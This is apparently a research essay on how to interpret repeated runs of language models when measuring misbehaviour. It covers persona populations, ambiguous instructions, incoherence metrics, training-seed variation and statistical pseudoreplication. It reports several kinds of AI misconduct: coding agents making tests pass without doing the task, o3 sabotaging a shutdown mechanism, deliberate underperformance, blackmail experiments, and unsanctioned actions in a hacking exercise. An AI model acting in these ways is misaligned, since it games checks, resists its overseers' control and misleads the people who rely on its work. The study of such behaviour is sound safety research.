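Suppose again that a coding agent makes the tests pass without doing the task in 20 of 100 runs. At least five explanations fit that rate. A fifth of the characters the model can play may be dishonest. The model may have a single disposition that makes it cheat one time in five. The prompt may be ambiguous, so the model interprets it differently in different runs. The model may be indifferent between fixing the code and getting round the tests. Or it may hold no stable position, so it follows incompatible rules in different runs.

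The choice between them has practical consequences. Rewriting the prompt would cure an ambiguity, for example, but would leave a dishonest character in place.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| A population of characters | Runs that cheat once also cheat at later, unrelated opportunities |
| One disposition | Cheating at one opportunity does not predict cheating at the next |
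| An ambiguous prompt | Cheating disappears when the instructions are clearer |
| Indifference | Most runs choose a neutral option when they have one |
| No stable position | Runs contradict each other even on clear questions with high stakes |

Two or more of these may be true together. An ambiguous prompt could, for instance, affect only some of a model's characters.

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make a case for the population view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that later training makes some versions of the assistant character more probable than others. Training on insecure code, for example, raises the probability of a malicious assistant, but also of a sarcastic one. The result is still a probability distribution, so they argue that chance and context affect which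 version appears in a given run.

Other researchers treat repeated runs as tosses of one coin. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) estimates a model's probability of failure by sending it identical prompts many times, and reports failures in about 5.5% of runs even at temperature 0. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests ability instead of misbehaviour, by having models write specifications, which are precise statements of what software should do. On half the tasks, success was "a coin whose bias sits somewhere in the middle". Yet the overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points across four repetitions of a 500-task test, so an average can be steady even when chance strongly affects the results on individual tasks.

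Counting the runs that misbehaved cannot distinguish these two views, just as it could not distinguish the model whose runs had either a 90% or a 10% chance of misbehaving from the one whose runs all had a 50% chance. Giving each run several opportunities to cheat would help. With five opportunities, if a fifth of runs adopt a character that always cheats and the rest never cheat, 20 runs in 100 will cheat every time and 80 will not cheat at all. If every opportunity instead carries an independent 20% chance of cheating, only about 33 runs in 100 will never cheat, and almost none will cheat all five times. But repeated cheating would not prove that a run had a dishonest character from the start, because its earlier cheating remains in its text and may lead to more.

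### Shutdown resistance and ambiguous instructions

A dispute over whether models resist being shut down shows how hard it can be to rule out ambiguity. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when it had been told beforehand to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation.

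Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested that interpretation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Google DeepMind, 2025). They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so a run in which it saved its work first counted as non-compliant.

| Condition | Compliant runs |
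|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a statement that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions. The researchers concluded that the models were trying to finish their task and could not tell which instruction took precedence. If a drive to survive had been competing with the instructions, the threat of replacement should have strengthened it, but compliance stayed at 100%. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for survival is possible, and such a preference could have had no visible effect against so firm an instruction. The model had sometimes stopped asking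 for problems in an attempt to comply, so the precedence wording also told it to keep asking. Part of the rise from 84% may come from removing that confusion.

Readers of the post challenged the word "ambiguity". One wrote that the instructions in the 84% condition were fairly clear, and that a person taking a quiz who had been told to let a stranger take their pen would not hide it. The researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison, since a player there might take a warning as part of the puzzle. In 89% of the non-compliant runs in that condition, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

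Another reader thought the models had understood the instructions well enough, recognised that staying switched on would help with the maths, and gave up that aim only when an explicit order outweighed it. *Why did my model do that?* makes the same point about tests in which o3 deliberately underperformed. A misbehaviour rate that falls smoothly as instructions become more explicit fits both a confused model and one weighing obedience against another motive. The rise in compliance from 7% to 84% to 100% therefore counts against a strong survival drive, but it doesn't settle whether the models were confused or were pursuing the task at the expense of an instruction. Palisade's own clearer prompts reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it, and they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts in Google DeepMind's environment.

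It would help to vary the clarity of the instructions and the strength of the motive separately, because a laboratory that changed only one could easily attribute all the misbehaviour to it. AISI varied them separately in a large study described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Stronger incentives led to more unsanctioned behaviour on average, but clarifications and other changes to the instructions had a comparable influence.

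### Questions that leave little room for excuses

*How to design environments for understanding model motives* advises researchers to write instructions with one clear interpretation. Graham and colleagues applied a similar idea to a whole set of questions and also tried to exclude indifference. As an example of indifference, they cite an experiment in which models had to choose which country's citizens to save. The models favoured one country with a certain probability, which could look like a preference, but when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

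The 175 questions, on which the insecure-code model and others contradicted themselves, are short and have either high stakes or a clearly desirable answer. They cover values, risky personal advice, AI safety, the model's circumstances, its self-knowledge, and users' delusions. In one, a user who has had four beers asks for confirmation that driving home is fine. Another asks what the model would do if it could copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. Answers are unrestricted, so a model can say that a question is unclear, and doing so in all 20 runs counts as a single position.

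A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the 20 answers to a question together and sorted them into groups, so that answers in different groups were incompatible. The score is the entropy of the groups, where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group *k*:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With natural logarithms, the score is in nats. Twenty compatible answers score 0, a split of 19 to 1 scores 0.20, a split of 16 to 4 scores 0.50, and five equal groups score 1.61. Raising *e* to the power *H* converts the score into a number of equally common positions, so 0.50 nats corresponds to about 1.6 positions.

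Sixteen commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 nats. A model would score this if it split 19 to 1 on three questions in ten and always took the same position on the rest. The narrowly trained model organisms scored between 0.10 and 0.85 nats higher. The insecure-code organism averaged 0.89 nats, equivalent to 2.4 positions per question.

These scores affect the plausibility of each explanation for the coding agent's 20%. If the agent is an ordinary commercial model, an 80-to-20 split would be far outside its usual range on clear questions, so ambiguity or indifference is a better guess. If it is a narrowly trained model organism, a lack of any stable position needs no special explanation. The comparison is loose because Graham and colleagues tested single answers, not agents at work.

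### Contradictions in narrowly trained models

The insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. These answers could still come from a population of characters, each consistent within its own run. Graham and colleagues asked every question in a separate run, so the scores cannot show whether any character would have stayed consistent.

Some answers don't fit a consistent character. Earlier researchers had trained a model, called Wolf, on harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and reported that it took on a Hitler persona. Graham and colleagues found that Wolf was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was. It seems to bring up Hitler in any context rather than play him. When asked how it differed from a standard assistant, the insecure-code model sometimes mentioned its ability to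 generate malware, but in one answer it claimed to specialise in romance writing.

Other contradictions look more like answers from two different characters. When asked about unintended goals, the insecure-code model gave one answer about striving for maximum power and, in another run, one about wanting a better world even if that meant breaking rules. Graham and colleagues suggest that the original model's harmless tendencies remained active and mixed with the new ones, but they did not examine the model's internal workings to confirm this.

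In a smaller experiment, Graham and colleagues separated the effect of wording from variation under fixed wording by asking 20 mostly factual questions in three ways each, for example with a promise of a tip, with a threat or neutrally. Where models contradicted themselves appreciably, the variation within one wording was several times as large as the extra variation between wordings. This counts against the idea that the organisms were coherent but easily swayed by cues.

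There are several reasons for caution. All the organisms came from one base model, GPT-4.1. The researchers themselves decided which questions were clear, and their idea of a desirable answer overlaps with what companies train commercial models to say. The insecure-code and reward-hacking organisms, which were the most incoherent, had also become less capable, with accuracy on school mathematics problems falling from 94% to 78% and 74%. This loss cannot explain all the incoherence, because other organisms contradicted themselves without it. Using an AI judge is probably a smaller concern. A second, much smaller judge agreed with the main one on whether an answer set contained more than one position in 92% of cases, and the main judge sorted all 87 artificial sets correctly.

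### Mixing in harmless data

Graham and colleagues also tried to make organisms more coherent. Adding written reasoning to the training data lowered the scores of three organisms by 0.16 to 0.33 nats, but their scores stayed well above those of the commercial models. Mixing the training data with an equal amount of harmless data brought scores back to the original model's level. They tried the second method only on two organisms trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, and describe it as promising but not conclusive.

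A model trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless data may still misbehave even if it rarely does so on standard questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when instructed to answer in the form of a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

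Running each of Graham and colleagues' questions twenty times would probably miss this kind of failure, since the questions contain no cue from the training data. This kind of failure also complicates the population view. If a fifth of a model's characters are dishonest under one prompt and none are under another, the population depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### Variation as a share of error

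Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure incoherence differently. They start from the question of whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They treat repeated runs as the behaviour of one fixed model and divide its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

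Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the correct answer. Variance is the scatter of runs around that average. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0, and one whose errors come entirely from variance has an error-incoherence of 1.

The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question, from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repair and multiple-choice questions about AI risk. On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. Long reasoning could just mean that the question is hard, so the researchers also divided the runs for each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was more incoherent, although the two halves had similar accuracy.

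Model size had a less consistent effect than task length. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of capable AI on hard tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable goal. In a later summary, they call the link with task length their most robust finding and the relationship with model intelligence inconsistent.

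### The objection to the metric

Graham and colleagues object that error-incoherence depends too much on whether a model's most common answer is correct. In the multiple-choice experiments, each run produced one letter, and the method for averaging the letters gives a result almost identical to the most common one. If $p_g$ is the share of runs with the correct answer and $p_m$ the share with the most common answer, the score for one question is approximately

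$$\text{Error-incoherence} \approx \frac{1 - p_m}{1 - p_g}$$

Whenever the most common answer is correct, the two shares are equal and the score is about 1. A model that is right in eight runs of nine therefore scores about 1, which counts as almost completely incoherent, while a model that gives the same wrong answer in eight runs of nine scores 0.125.

If the formula is applied to the coding agent, with honest work as the correct answer, cheating in 20 runs of 100 scores about 1 and cheating in 80 scores 0.25, although the runs split 80 to 20 in both cases. Hägele and colleagues report similar results with other definitions of error, including one that uses squared differences. For a single yes-or-no outcome, that version has the same weakness. If the agent works honestly with probability *q*, its error is 1 − *q*, its squared bias is (1 − *q*)² and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Dividing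 variance by error gives *q*, so an agent that cheats 20% of the time scores 0.8, and the score adds no information to the cheating rate.

Error-incoherence is more informative over many scenarios because it distinguishes consistent failure in particular situations from occasional failure in all of them. If an agent always cheats in two scenarios out of ten and never in the others, its overall rate is 20% and its error-incoherence is 0. If it cheats 20% of the time in all ten, its overall rate is the same, but its error-incoherence is 0.8 using the squared version.

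Adding up wrong answers over many questions can, however, produce a misleading trend with model size. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It is always wrong on four questions and right in eight runs of ten on the other six, giving 52 wrong answers, of which 12 depart from its usual answer. Its approximate incoherence score is 12/52, or 0.23. A larger model is right in nine runs of ten on every question, so all 10 of its wrong answers are departures and its score is 1. The larger model appears far more incoherent even though it departs from its usual answer less often, in 10 runs rather than 12.

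Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data for three families of open-weight models using four other measures, including entropy and how often two runs disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. This seriously weakens the claim that larger language models become more incoherent on hard questions. It weakens the finding about reasoning length less, because accuracy was lower on the questions that needed more reasoning, and lower accuracy would tend to reduce the score.

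That finding has a different weakness. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, answers in the longer half of the runs would vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model was answering.

Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the reanalysis, but one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, did respond to an earlier critic. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argued that a model with tiny bias and slightly less tiny variance would count as highly incoherent, and that this would not guarantee that it was safe. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the measure describes the make-up of errors, not their frequency. If a model pursued an unintended goal, high error-incoherence would suggest that the goal was not consistent between runs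 or over time.

Claims about consistency over time within a run need separate evidence. In a reply to the same critic, one of the paper's authors conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed the narrower term "cross-sample error-consistency". The author said this was different from consistency among the errors within a single transcript, which the paper had not studied. If each run produced a character with a different aim, the model would score as incoherent across runs, even if every character pursued its aim consistently from beginning to end.

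### Sorting the misbehaving runs

Most tests of misbehaviour still report a rate for each model and scenario. In *AM-BENCH*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also examine the reasoning in individual runs. They ran ten models 25 times in each of 35 workplace scenarios at temperature 1. A judge model checked each run's written reasoning for awareness of a threat to the agent, awareness of an opportunity to misbehave, recognition that using the opportunity would be wrong, and a justification for the choice. They interpret misbehaviour with all four as a failure of values. If any of the four is missing, they think the model may have been unable to understand its situation, or its written reasoning may not reflect what drove the choice.

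The coding laboratory could sort its 20 cheating runs in this way. An ambiguous prompt would be a good explanation if the model's reasoning in most of them assumed that the user only wanted the tests to pass, and a poor one if most included a statement that deleting the test was wrong before the model did it anyway. The laboratory could not rely on the reasoning alone, because in the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues, declarations about self-preservation had almost no effect on what the model went on to do. The laboratory could also rewrite the prompt to forbid changes to the tests and run it another 100 times, a check that does not depend on the model's account of itself.

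## Which population a set of runs represents

The third premise of the argument for treating runs as animals is that the runs are a sample of the population the claim is about. They can be a fair sample for a claim about one model in one scenario. But researchers who build model organisms often make claims about a training method, for example that training on insecure code makes models misbehave. The population for that claim includes every model the same recipe could have produced with a different training seed.

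### One trained subject, a thousand runs

Suppose a laboratory suspects that a new training method makes coding agents cheat more. It trains one model with the new method and one with the old, and runs each 1,000 times. The first model cheats in 300 runs and the second in 200. The standard error of the difference is 1.9 percentage points, so the 10-point gap leaves little doubt that the two models differ.

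The two methods may still be equally good. Suppose the cheating rates of models trained by a single method with different seeds have a standard deviation of 10 points. The gap between two such models would have a standard deviation of 14 points and would be at least 10 points about half the time. The experiment has 2,000 runs but only one subject per method, like the comparison of one male and one female mouse weighed five times each.

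*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives an example of this kind of pseudoreplication from research on computer networks. A researcher who simulates a network once and records what happens to a million packets has "one experimental unit, observed a million times". In a study of a training method, the experimental unit is a trained model, and its cheating rate counts as one observation.

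*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained on grid maps, gives a formula for how much each source of variation adds to the uncertainty of an average. With prompts in place of maps, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{prompt}}}{n_s n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_p n_r}$$

$n_s$ is the number of training seeds, $n_p$ the number of prompts and $n_r$ the number of runs of each model on each prompt. The first variance comes from real differences between models trained with different seeds. The second comes from some models doing unusually badly on particular prompts, and the third from variation between runs of one model on one prompt. A claim about prompts outside the test needs a further term, $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}/n_p$. The number of runs appears only in the third term, so extra runs cannot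 reduce the first.

Suppose a method produces models that cheat 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between models, and the laboratory uses one prompt.

| Models trained | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error of the method's average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 5.0 points |
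| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.4 points |

The laboratory learns more about the method from a hundred runs spread over ten models than from a million runs of one model. If it treated 1,000 runs of one model as 1,000 subjects, it would report a standard error of 1.3 points, about an eighth of the true value.

In this example, differences between models account for only 6% of the variance among single runs, far below the average repeatability of 0.37 for animal behaviour. They still dominate the uncertainty because averaging over many runs removes nearly all of the other 94%.

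Few studies have measured variation from retraining and variation from sampling side by side. *The FID Lottery* (2026) did so for image generators, using FID, a score for how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones. It trained 25 models from one recipe and scored ten sets of images from each. Retraining changed the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images did. This ratio depends on the design, because scoring larger sets of images would reduce the variation from sampling but not the variation from retraining.

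Studies of misalignment can have many runs but few models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports misalignment rates for three organisms, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Each answered 168 prompts eight times, for 1,344 answers per organism, and the rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. The financial organism is very probably more misaligned than the medical one. But there is only one organism per dataset, so these figures cannot establish that bad financial advice is the more harmful training data. If changing the training seed alone shifts rates by about 5 points, a gap of this size would not be surprising. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) plots three seeds for each of its fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, so readers can at least see whether the seeds agree.

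### Recipe, training seed and run

In the earlier analogy, the weights stood for genes, and the random draw of tokens was the closest match to developmental noise. But the training that produces the weights also involves chance events. If the claim is about a training method, a better analogy treats the method as the genes and the chance events in training as developmental noise.

| Language model | Animal |
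|---|---|
| Recipe and training data | Genotype |
| Training seed | Chance in development |
| Trained weights | The grown individual |
| Run | Behaviour on one occasion |

On this mapping, models trained from one recipe with different seeds correspond to the genetically identical mollies, and a thousand runs of one model correspond to one molly tested a thousand times.

For the mapping to be useful, models trained with the same recipe should differ from each other, and the differences should last. Lasting differences are easy to get because a model's weights do not change between runs. If one training seed produces a model that cheats in 30% of runs, researchers can measure that rate today and again next month.

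Some of the earliest evidence on the first condition came from neuroscientists who use image-recognition networks as models of the brain. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of images correctly. The researchers then used 1,000 test images to measure how differently each layer responded to every pair of images, and compared these measurements between networks. The first layers were very similar, but in the last layer, two networks' measurements shared only 44% of their variance. Changing the starting weights had about as much effect as training on a completely separate set of images of the same kinds of object.

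Mehrer and colleagues found that the networks arranged the ten categories in much the same way but placed individual images differently within them, which accounted for most of the disagreement. They concluded that neuroscientists may need to draw inferences from groups of networks, as they do from groups of brains.

Language models show a similar pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 small models, with ten training seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined the starting weights and which training texts went into each batch. Average accuracy was consistent across seeds, apart from two models of the largest size whose training error had suddenly spiked. Agreement between seeds on individual questions was only moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, settled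 at about 0.5. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, that would mean two models giving the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

Averaging over hundreds of questions hides much of the difference between seeds. A misbehaviour rate from a single scenario is more like a score on one question than an average over many, so it may vary more between seeds than ordinary test scores do.

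### Skills that some seeds never acquire

The training seed can also determine whether a model has an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) examined ten training seeds at each of the same five sizes. In one task, the model was given the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and had to continue the repeated sequence by predicting 9. At the smaller sizes, models trained from some seeds learned to do this and models trained from others never did. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten models learned it, though at different points in training.

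Baherwani and colleagues found that each successful model learned the task abruptly, and that the jump coincided with new patterns in a few attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. One head came to attend to the preceding token and another to the place where the sequence had appeared before. When the researchers imposed these patterns on the version of the model saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared. This resembles the fruit flies, in which a chance event in development affected the wiring of one animal's brain.

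Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used enough seeds to see the shape of the distribution. Training dozens of large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, randomized the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained the models further on mixtures of news articles and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

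For the smaller model, the results depended on the share of MMLU questions in the mixture:

- At 5%, most of the 80 models scored close to zero, because they did not produce answers in the multiple-choice format.
- At 10%, the models split into two groups. One stayed near zero and the other scored 25%, the level of random guessing, or better.
- Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better.

The larger model did not split into two groups at the 10% mixture; all 80 versions scored at about chance or higher. Where the split did occur, it also appeared in a continuous measure of how much probability the models gave to the correct answer, so it was not a by-product of marking answers right or wrong.

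An average can misrepresent a two-peaked distribution. If half of the models score zero and half score 30%, the mean is 15%, which no model scores. Using only a few seeds can also mislead, because with an even split, three seeds would all fall in the same group a quarter of the time, and a laboratory would see consistent results and miss the other group.

These 80 models shared almost all their original weights, so their spread may not match that of 80 models trained from scratch. However, Zhao and colleagues found the same clustering when they trained small models from scratch to add long numbers, using hundreds of seeds. Some of the models could add numbers longer than any in their training data, and others could not.

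### Insecure code on two seeds

For model organisms, the most interesting question is whether misalignment also depends on the seed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open-weight models from four families on insecure code, with two seeds each. For comparison, they trained the same models on secure code. Each resulting model completed 240 sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times. A judge model scored each model's 720 completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the average score was after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

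| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned on both seeds. The other three models in the table did so only on the second seed, and the remaining seven on neither. A laboratory would have found the effect in two of the 12 models if it had used only the first seed, and in five if it had used only the second.

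This comparison probably overstates the role of the seed. Two results can differ in significance without differing reliably from each other, and all ten differences in the table point the same way. The second seed gave the larger effect in all five models. A seed can fix the order of the training examples, and one order may have been worse for every model, but two seeds are too few to distinguish this from luck.

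The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein tested versions saved at intervals during about 40 steps of training. The last version of Qwen3-235B without significant misalignment was saved at step 24 on one seed and at step 12 on the other. If training had stopped between those steps, they would have found significant misalignment on only one seed.

The choice of seed might have mattered much less with a different dataset. When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned by the same test. This fits what Zhao and colleagues found, where seeds gave different results at the 10% mixture but similar results when the mixture contained plenty of test questions. Seeds seem to matter most when a training recipe is only just strong enough to produce an effect. A researcher who has trained only one model usually cannot tell whether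 the recipe is that borderline.

### Rounding errors during training

Even the recipe and the seed together may not determine the model. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, July 2026) studied this with a tiny model of 11,856 weights, which learned to give the last digit of the sum of two digits, so that 7 + 5 gives 2. Models trained on such tasks sometimes show grokking, which means they suddenly generalize to unseen sums long after memorizing the training examples. Ootani counted a model as successful if it reached 70% accuracy on unseen sums.

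Ootani trained the model with 300 seeds, first using one processor thread and then using four. The number of threads changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, which affects how the results are rounded. The outcome changed for 49 of the 300 seeds. Accuracy fell from 80% to zero for one of them and rose from 25% to 100% for another. But 21 seeds lost the ability and 28 gained it, so the number of successes barely changed, from 74 to 81. Switching from a processor to a graphics chip had a similar effect. The outcome changed for 19 of 100 seeds, while the number of successes went from 86 to 85.

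Single seeds had misled Ootani earlier in the project. In one comparison, the graphics chip seemed to suppress learning, with a result of 45% against 95%, but the difference vanished with enough seeds to measure a rate.

Rounding during training, unlike rounding while a model writes an answer, can change the weights that every later run uses. In the mapping, developmental chance therefore has to include the numerical environment as well as the seed. Ootani does not claim that large models are this sensitive to rounding, since averaging over many weights might reduce such small errors.

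The success rate over many seeds was stable, although individual outcomes varied from seed to seed. That rate is a property of the recipe, much as the range of body weights in one of Gärtner's inbred strains was a property of the strain.

### Where the mapping is loose

Training data are an imperfect analogue of genotype, because learning knowledge and habits from text is more like upbringing than inheritance. This makes little difference when counting subjects, because every model from the recipe shares the same data, just as every mouse in a standardized study shares the same genes and cage conditions. It would matter when dividing the variance among models into inherited and environmental parts.

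Runs of a model are also more independent than occasions in an animal's life. A mouse that explored an arena on Monday may remember it on Friday. Each run starts from the same weights with no trace of earlier runs, unless the software gives the model a memory. Runs are therefore better than repeated animal tests for estimating how often one individual does something. But a long run accumulates text that shapes its later behaviour, so it can contain many occasions.

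Researchers make most model organisms by fine-tuning a model that someone else has already trained. Repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds varies only this last stage, so the resulting models share the rest of their history. For example, the incoherent organisms that Graham and colleagues tested all came from GPT-4.1. A claim about what fine-tuning on insecure code does to GPT-4.1 needs several fine-tuning seeds, and a claim about language models in general also needs several original models, such as Schreiber and Goldstein's 12.

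Repeating pretraining is expensive. *Pythia* (2023) trained one copy of each model because 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars in computing. Van der Wal and colleagues later added nine seeds to this family of models, but only for the five smallest sizes. Fine-tuning takes far less computing. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment it took 43 steps on 5,400 examples of code, whereas the Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps.

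Remedies applied to a trained model add another source of variation between runs. One example is machine unlearning, a group of methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) sets out a procedure in which researchers train the starting model several times with different seeds and then apply the unlearning method several times to each resulting model. Applying the method twenty times to one starting model would be like testing a treatment on twenty clones of one patient, where the results might all agree because of something peculiar to that patient.

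### Runs as a sample of people

Some researchers use runs to represent a population of people rather than of models. They describe a person in the prompt, ask the model to answer a survey as that person, and hope that repeated answers will vary the way real people's answers do. Qiu and colleagues found too little variety in the model's answers to a word-naming task, and two studies from late 2026 measured the shortfall more broadly.

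In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave models 31 attributes of a real respondent to the European Social Survey, such as country, age, education and personal values. They then compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondent's own. The attributes explained 19% of the variance in the real answers. The other 81% was variation among people who could not be distinguished by those attributes.

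To find out whether repetition would restore this missing variation, they had GPT-5-mini answer every question three times for each of 1,000 respondents. The variance between repeated answers was 12% of the unexplained human variance, ranging from 4.5% for life satisfaction to 31.5% for a question about loyalty to leaders. Some of the human variance comes from inconsistency or error in people's answers, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the stable difference in opinion is missing.

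More randomness would not solve the problem. Two people with the same attributes who disagree about immigration today will probably still disagree next month. But when two runs give different answers, nothing ties either answer to a particular person, and the next two runs may give them in reverse order. Suchecki and Florès therefore treat model randomness and differences between individuals as separate quantities.

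The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the model. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 258 experiments on human reasoning from 100 papers and tested 50 models on them. For four models, it compared the variability of repeated answers at temperature 1 with the variability among human participants.

| Model | Share of human variability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% |
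| Gemma 4 | 14% |
| Claude Opus | 10% |

A model can have information about how people differ even when its runs vary little. Wu and colleagues also asked models to estimate the whole distribution of answers that a group of people would give. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates for text experiments had a median distance of 0.11 from the human distribution, compared with 0.29 for ten repeated runs of the same model.

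### When one model is the whole population

A company about to release a model may have no interest in the models that other training seeds would have produced, because its customers will use this one. If the model deceives them, the harm depends on how often these weights produce deception, which can be estimated directly from repeated runs. From this point of view, there is no need to train models from more seeds.

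The reply is right for claims about that model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives the general principle that the experimental unit is the model when researchers compare several models, the prompt condition when they vary the prompt within one model, and the run when they test how reliably one model repeats itself.

Runs were the right unit in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, for example. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 35%. The range describes Mythos 5 in that exercise, so interpreting it doesn't require data from another model.

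The reply holds only while the model's weights stay the same. An updated model is a new subject, even if it keeps its name, so the old runs are evidence about the previous version.

The runs also have to cover the situations that the claim covers. A thousand runs of one prompt sample only one situation. Suppose a deployed model cheats on 20% of coding tasks overall, but its rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If a laboratory picks one task at random and runs it 1,000 times, its estimate of the overall rate has a standard error of about 30 points. With ten runs on each of 100 randomly chosen tasks, the standard error is about 3 points. Dubiński and colleagues' poisoned-recipe model, for example, misbehaved more in some situations than in others.

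The reply fails when the claim is about causes. Suppose the company says that its new training method halved the rate of deception, and supports this with 1,000 runs each of the old and new models. The runs can show that the new model deceives less, which may be all a customer needs to know, but they can't show that the method was responsible or that it will do the same for the next model, because each method has produced only one model.

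Some claims about training methods need only one subject. A single misaligned model proves that a recipe can produce misalignment, and researchers build many model organisms to prove claims of this kind. We can infer little from such a model about how often the recipe produces misalignment. A single well-behaved model is much weaker evidence that the recipe cannot produce it, as Llama-3.1-70B's two seeds illustrate. If one seed in five produced a misaligned model, a laboratory that trained three models would see no misalignment about half the time, however many runs it collected from each.

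## Holding the variation fixed

Researchers who control the computer a model runs on have four main ways to remove most of the variation between runs.

| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | The random numbers used to draw tokens | Rounding differences |
| Greedy decoding | The choice of token, which is always the likeliest | Rounding differences that reverse near-ties |
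| Higher numerical precision | Most of the effect of rounding | The random draw and a few very close ties |
| Batch-invariant kernels | The order of additions at any batch size | The random draw, and changes of chip or software |

None of these methods controls what an agent gets back from the computer it works on, such as an error message from a slow web server.

### One seed is one draw

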